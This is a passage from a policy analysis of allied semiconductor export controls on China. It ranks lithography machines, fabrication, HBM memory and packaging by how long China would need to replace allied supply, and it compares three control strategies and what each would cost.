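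The Korean news article *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) reported in September that CXMT was one product generation behind the Korean companies, but three to five years behind in yield and performance. On that estimate, CXMT would reach their present standard between 2029 and 2031, by which time those companies would have advanced further. Huawei's plans suggest similar timing. Epoch AI infers from the bandwidth Huawei promises for the Ascend 970 in late 2028 that the company expects Chinese memory to be somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by then.

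China could therefore have plenty of HBM by about 2030 but still lack the best HBM. Zakaria expects a shortage of advanced equipment to keep holding Chinese HBM back, so controls on that equipment also prolong the control on memory.

China already packages chips in high volume. Four of the world's ten largest packaging and testing contractors in 2024 were Chinese, according to CSET. No one appears to have forecast when they will match TSMC's largest packages. The closest indication is Huawei's plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend chip in 2030.

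### The ranking

The table ranks the stages by how long China would probably need to replace allied supply at volume. The governments column counts the governments whose suppliers matter most for each stage.

| Stage | Allied share of supply | China's gap today | Chinese substitute at volume | Stockpile in China | Governments that must agree | Does it limit China now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
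| 1. EUV machines | 100% | Prototype has made no chips | 2037–2044 | Second-hand parts only | Netherlands for machines; Germany and US for key parts | Yes, in chip performance |
| 2. Immersion DUV machines | 100% in 2024 | Best machine resembles a 2008 design | 2032–2038 for 7 nm work | Several hundred machines | Netherlands and Japan; US for parts | Limits growth more than current output |
| 3. Leading-edge fabrication | Nearly all at 5 nm and below | Half of TSMC's transistor density | 7 nm class already; better chips probably need EUV | TSMC dies, largely used up | Taiwan, South Korea and US | Yes, in chip performance |
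| 4. Other advanced tools | Nearly 90% in dry etching and deposition | Small in some types, very large in others | No dated forecast; perhaps the 2030s | Large, but poorly documented | US, Japan and Netherlands; South Korea for some | Partly, through yields |
| 5. HBM | 97% | Three to five years | Small volumes in 2027; ample supply about 2028–2031 | 13 million stacks, due to run out in 2026 | South Korea and US | Yes, in the number of chips |
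| 6. Advanced packaging | Most world capacity, but little of what China uses | Largest packages and stacked logic | Already at volume | Growing stock of bonding machines | Four or more, including Netherlands and Austria | No, apart from packaging failures |

Fabrication ranks below immersion machines because SMIC can already make usable dies in volume, though at high cost. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5–7 nm-class processes through the end of the decade.

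The ranking is least certain for the other tools. A detailed ranking would split them, with atomic layer deposition near immersion lithography and simple cleaning machines near the bottom.

The order at the top depends heavily on the pace of Chinese engineering. If Chinese companies went from their 2025 prototypes to commercial production in half the time ASML took, immersion machines would be ready in 2029 or 2030 and EUV machines in 2031 or 2032. Those dates overlap or closely follow the estimate for ample HBM, so lithography would lose most of its advantage as a long-term control. The best early sign of this faster pace would be SMIC using many Chinese machines to make wafers it sells, which AI Futures Project considers far more informative than any announcement of a new machine.

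### A delay of two years or of ten

How useful a control is depends on the period a government cares about. Extending the earlier calculation for hybrid bonders gives the part of that period that a shortage would cover:

years of shortage = earlier of (end of the period, date of the substitute) − later of (today, date the shortage begins)

The next table starts at the beginning of 2027 and takes each forecast year to mean the start of that year. It assumes that the allies ban new immersion machines, parts and servicing in 2027. It also assumes that China's existing machines and spare parts cover its needs for two years.

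| Control | Shortage begins | Substitute | Years of shortage by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Already begun | 2037–2044 | 2 | 10 |
| Immersion DUV machines, parts and servicing | 2029 | 2032–2038 | 0 | 3–8 |
| HBM | Already begun | 2028–2031 | 1–2 | 1–4 |

EUV ranks first for both a two-year and a ten-year delay, but the ban on exporting it to China has been in place since 2019, so governments gain nothing new by keeping it. The ban also reduces the quality of China's chips more than the number it makes. For a two-year delay, governments would do best to focus additional effort on HBM, by stopping smuggling and restricting CXMT's access to equipment. For a ten-year delay, immersion lithography is the better target, because HBM controls may stop working within four years.

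The immersion ban could limit output sooner. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work on site in China. Output might fall within a year if local engineers could not take over the maintenance. If they could, existing machines would keep running well past 2029, and a ban would mainly prevent expansion.

The immersion control would affect memory as well as logic. CXMT and SMIC are both waiting for the first Chinese machines, and every machine that goes to one is unavailable to the other.

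### Capacity outside allied reach

Companies other than SMIC and CXMT could also weaken allied control. Epoch AI expects three smaller Chinese memory makers, XMC, JHICC and SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Zhejiang Province has set a five-year target of designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nm, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. Such targets are ambitions more than forecasts, but more producers would be harder to cover with controls that name companies individually.

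Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also own plants in China. These mostly make flash memory, ordinary DRAM and older logic chips, so they contribute little to AI chip output now. Allied governments have legal power over the owners, but Beijing physically controls the sites. The DRAM plants are more sensitive than the others because HBM is made from DRAM. If China seized one, it would gain working production lines and trained local staff, though the lines would still need foreign parts and software. Selling a plant to a Chinese company would carry the same risk, which is why the MATCH Act would end a plant's exemption when its ownership changes.

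Toolmaking has also spread. Allen's study for CSIS describes large expansions by KLA and Applied Materials in Singapore, and Lam Research's biggest factory is in Malaysia. Chinese customers have begun to require that toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. The foreign direct product rule can still cover these machines, but neither Singapore nor Malaysia was party to the 2023 understanding between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo, so their officials have less reason to help with enforcement.

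A supplier based in an allied country can also have a Chinese owner. Mattson Technology, the leading supplier of tools that strip leftover coating from wafers, is based in the United States, but a Beijing state investor has owned it since 2016.

No producer outside China and the allied countries yet makes leading logic dies or HBM in volume. New factories elsewhere could matter by the late 2030s, but they would probably depend on the same allied toolmakers at first.

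### Three policies and what they cost

One policy is to control whichever stage currently limits output, so the allies would concentrate on HBM now and move to logic wafers when memory became plentiful. This works quickly and costs allied companies little during a shortage, but officials would have to act on each shift before Chinese buyers stocked up, and they failed to do that with HBM in 2024. Each new rule would also give another group of Chinese suppliers a protected home market. Allen argues that half measures of this kind bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

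The allies could instead control lithography, the stage that takes longest to replace. Few governments would have to cooperate, and the rules could stay the same for years. ASML would bear most of the direct cost, since its sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, over a third of its revenue. Washington would also have to accept a dispute with the Dutch government, probable Chinese retaliation, and several years in which Chinese factories kept making dies on the machines they already had.

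A complete ban on ASML's immersion lithography machines could also bring a Chinese substitute forward by some years. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines because ASML's give higher yields and process more wafers. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a home-grown one in its plants. Chinese toolmakers cannot find and fix their machines' faults without real production, and a ban would force SMIC and CXMT to become their test customers.

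That drawback alone is not enough reason to reject an immersion ban. SMIC is already testing Yuliangsheng's machines, so part of the harm has already occurred. And if a ban in 2027 brought the substitute forward from 2036 to 2033, China would still have far fewer machines for several years than it could have imported. The ban would be a mistake only if existing machines lasted almost until the Chinese ones were ready.

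The third policy is to control several stages at once. Its main advantage is that it blocks the workarounds for each single control. If only HBM is scarce, Huawei can put more logic on each chip or use slower memory, both of which need wafers. If only lithography is restricted, Huawei can get more from each wafer by buying better memory. Controlling several stages also protects against a forecast proving wrong, for example because CXMT makes an early breakthrough.

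Controlling many stages at once has the most drawbacks. Controls on stages with spare capacity take sales from allied companies without reducing China's output at first. Every added stage brings in more governments, more products for BIS's small staff to police and more companies with a reason to lobby for exemptions. Broad rules have also been the most likely to provoke China into using its rare-earth controls.

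A narrower combination would avoid some of these drawbacks. The allies could keep the EUV ban, restrict parts and servicing for immersion machines, and enforce the HBM rule more strictly, while leaving most packaging equipment and tools for older chips alone. The HBM rule would be the main limit on China's AI chip output until about 2030, followed by the lithography controls. Washington would need cooperation from the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Japan may be the hardest to persuade because Tokyo Electron depends on Chinese customers and the country is short of dysprosium.
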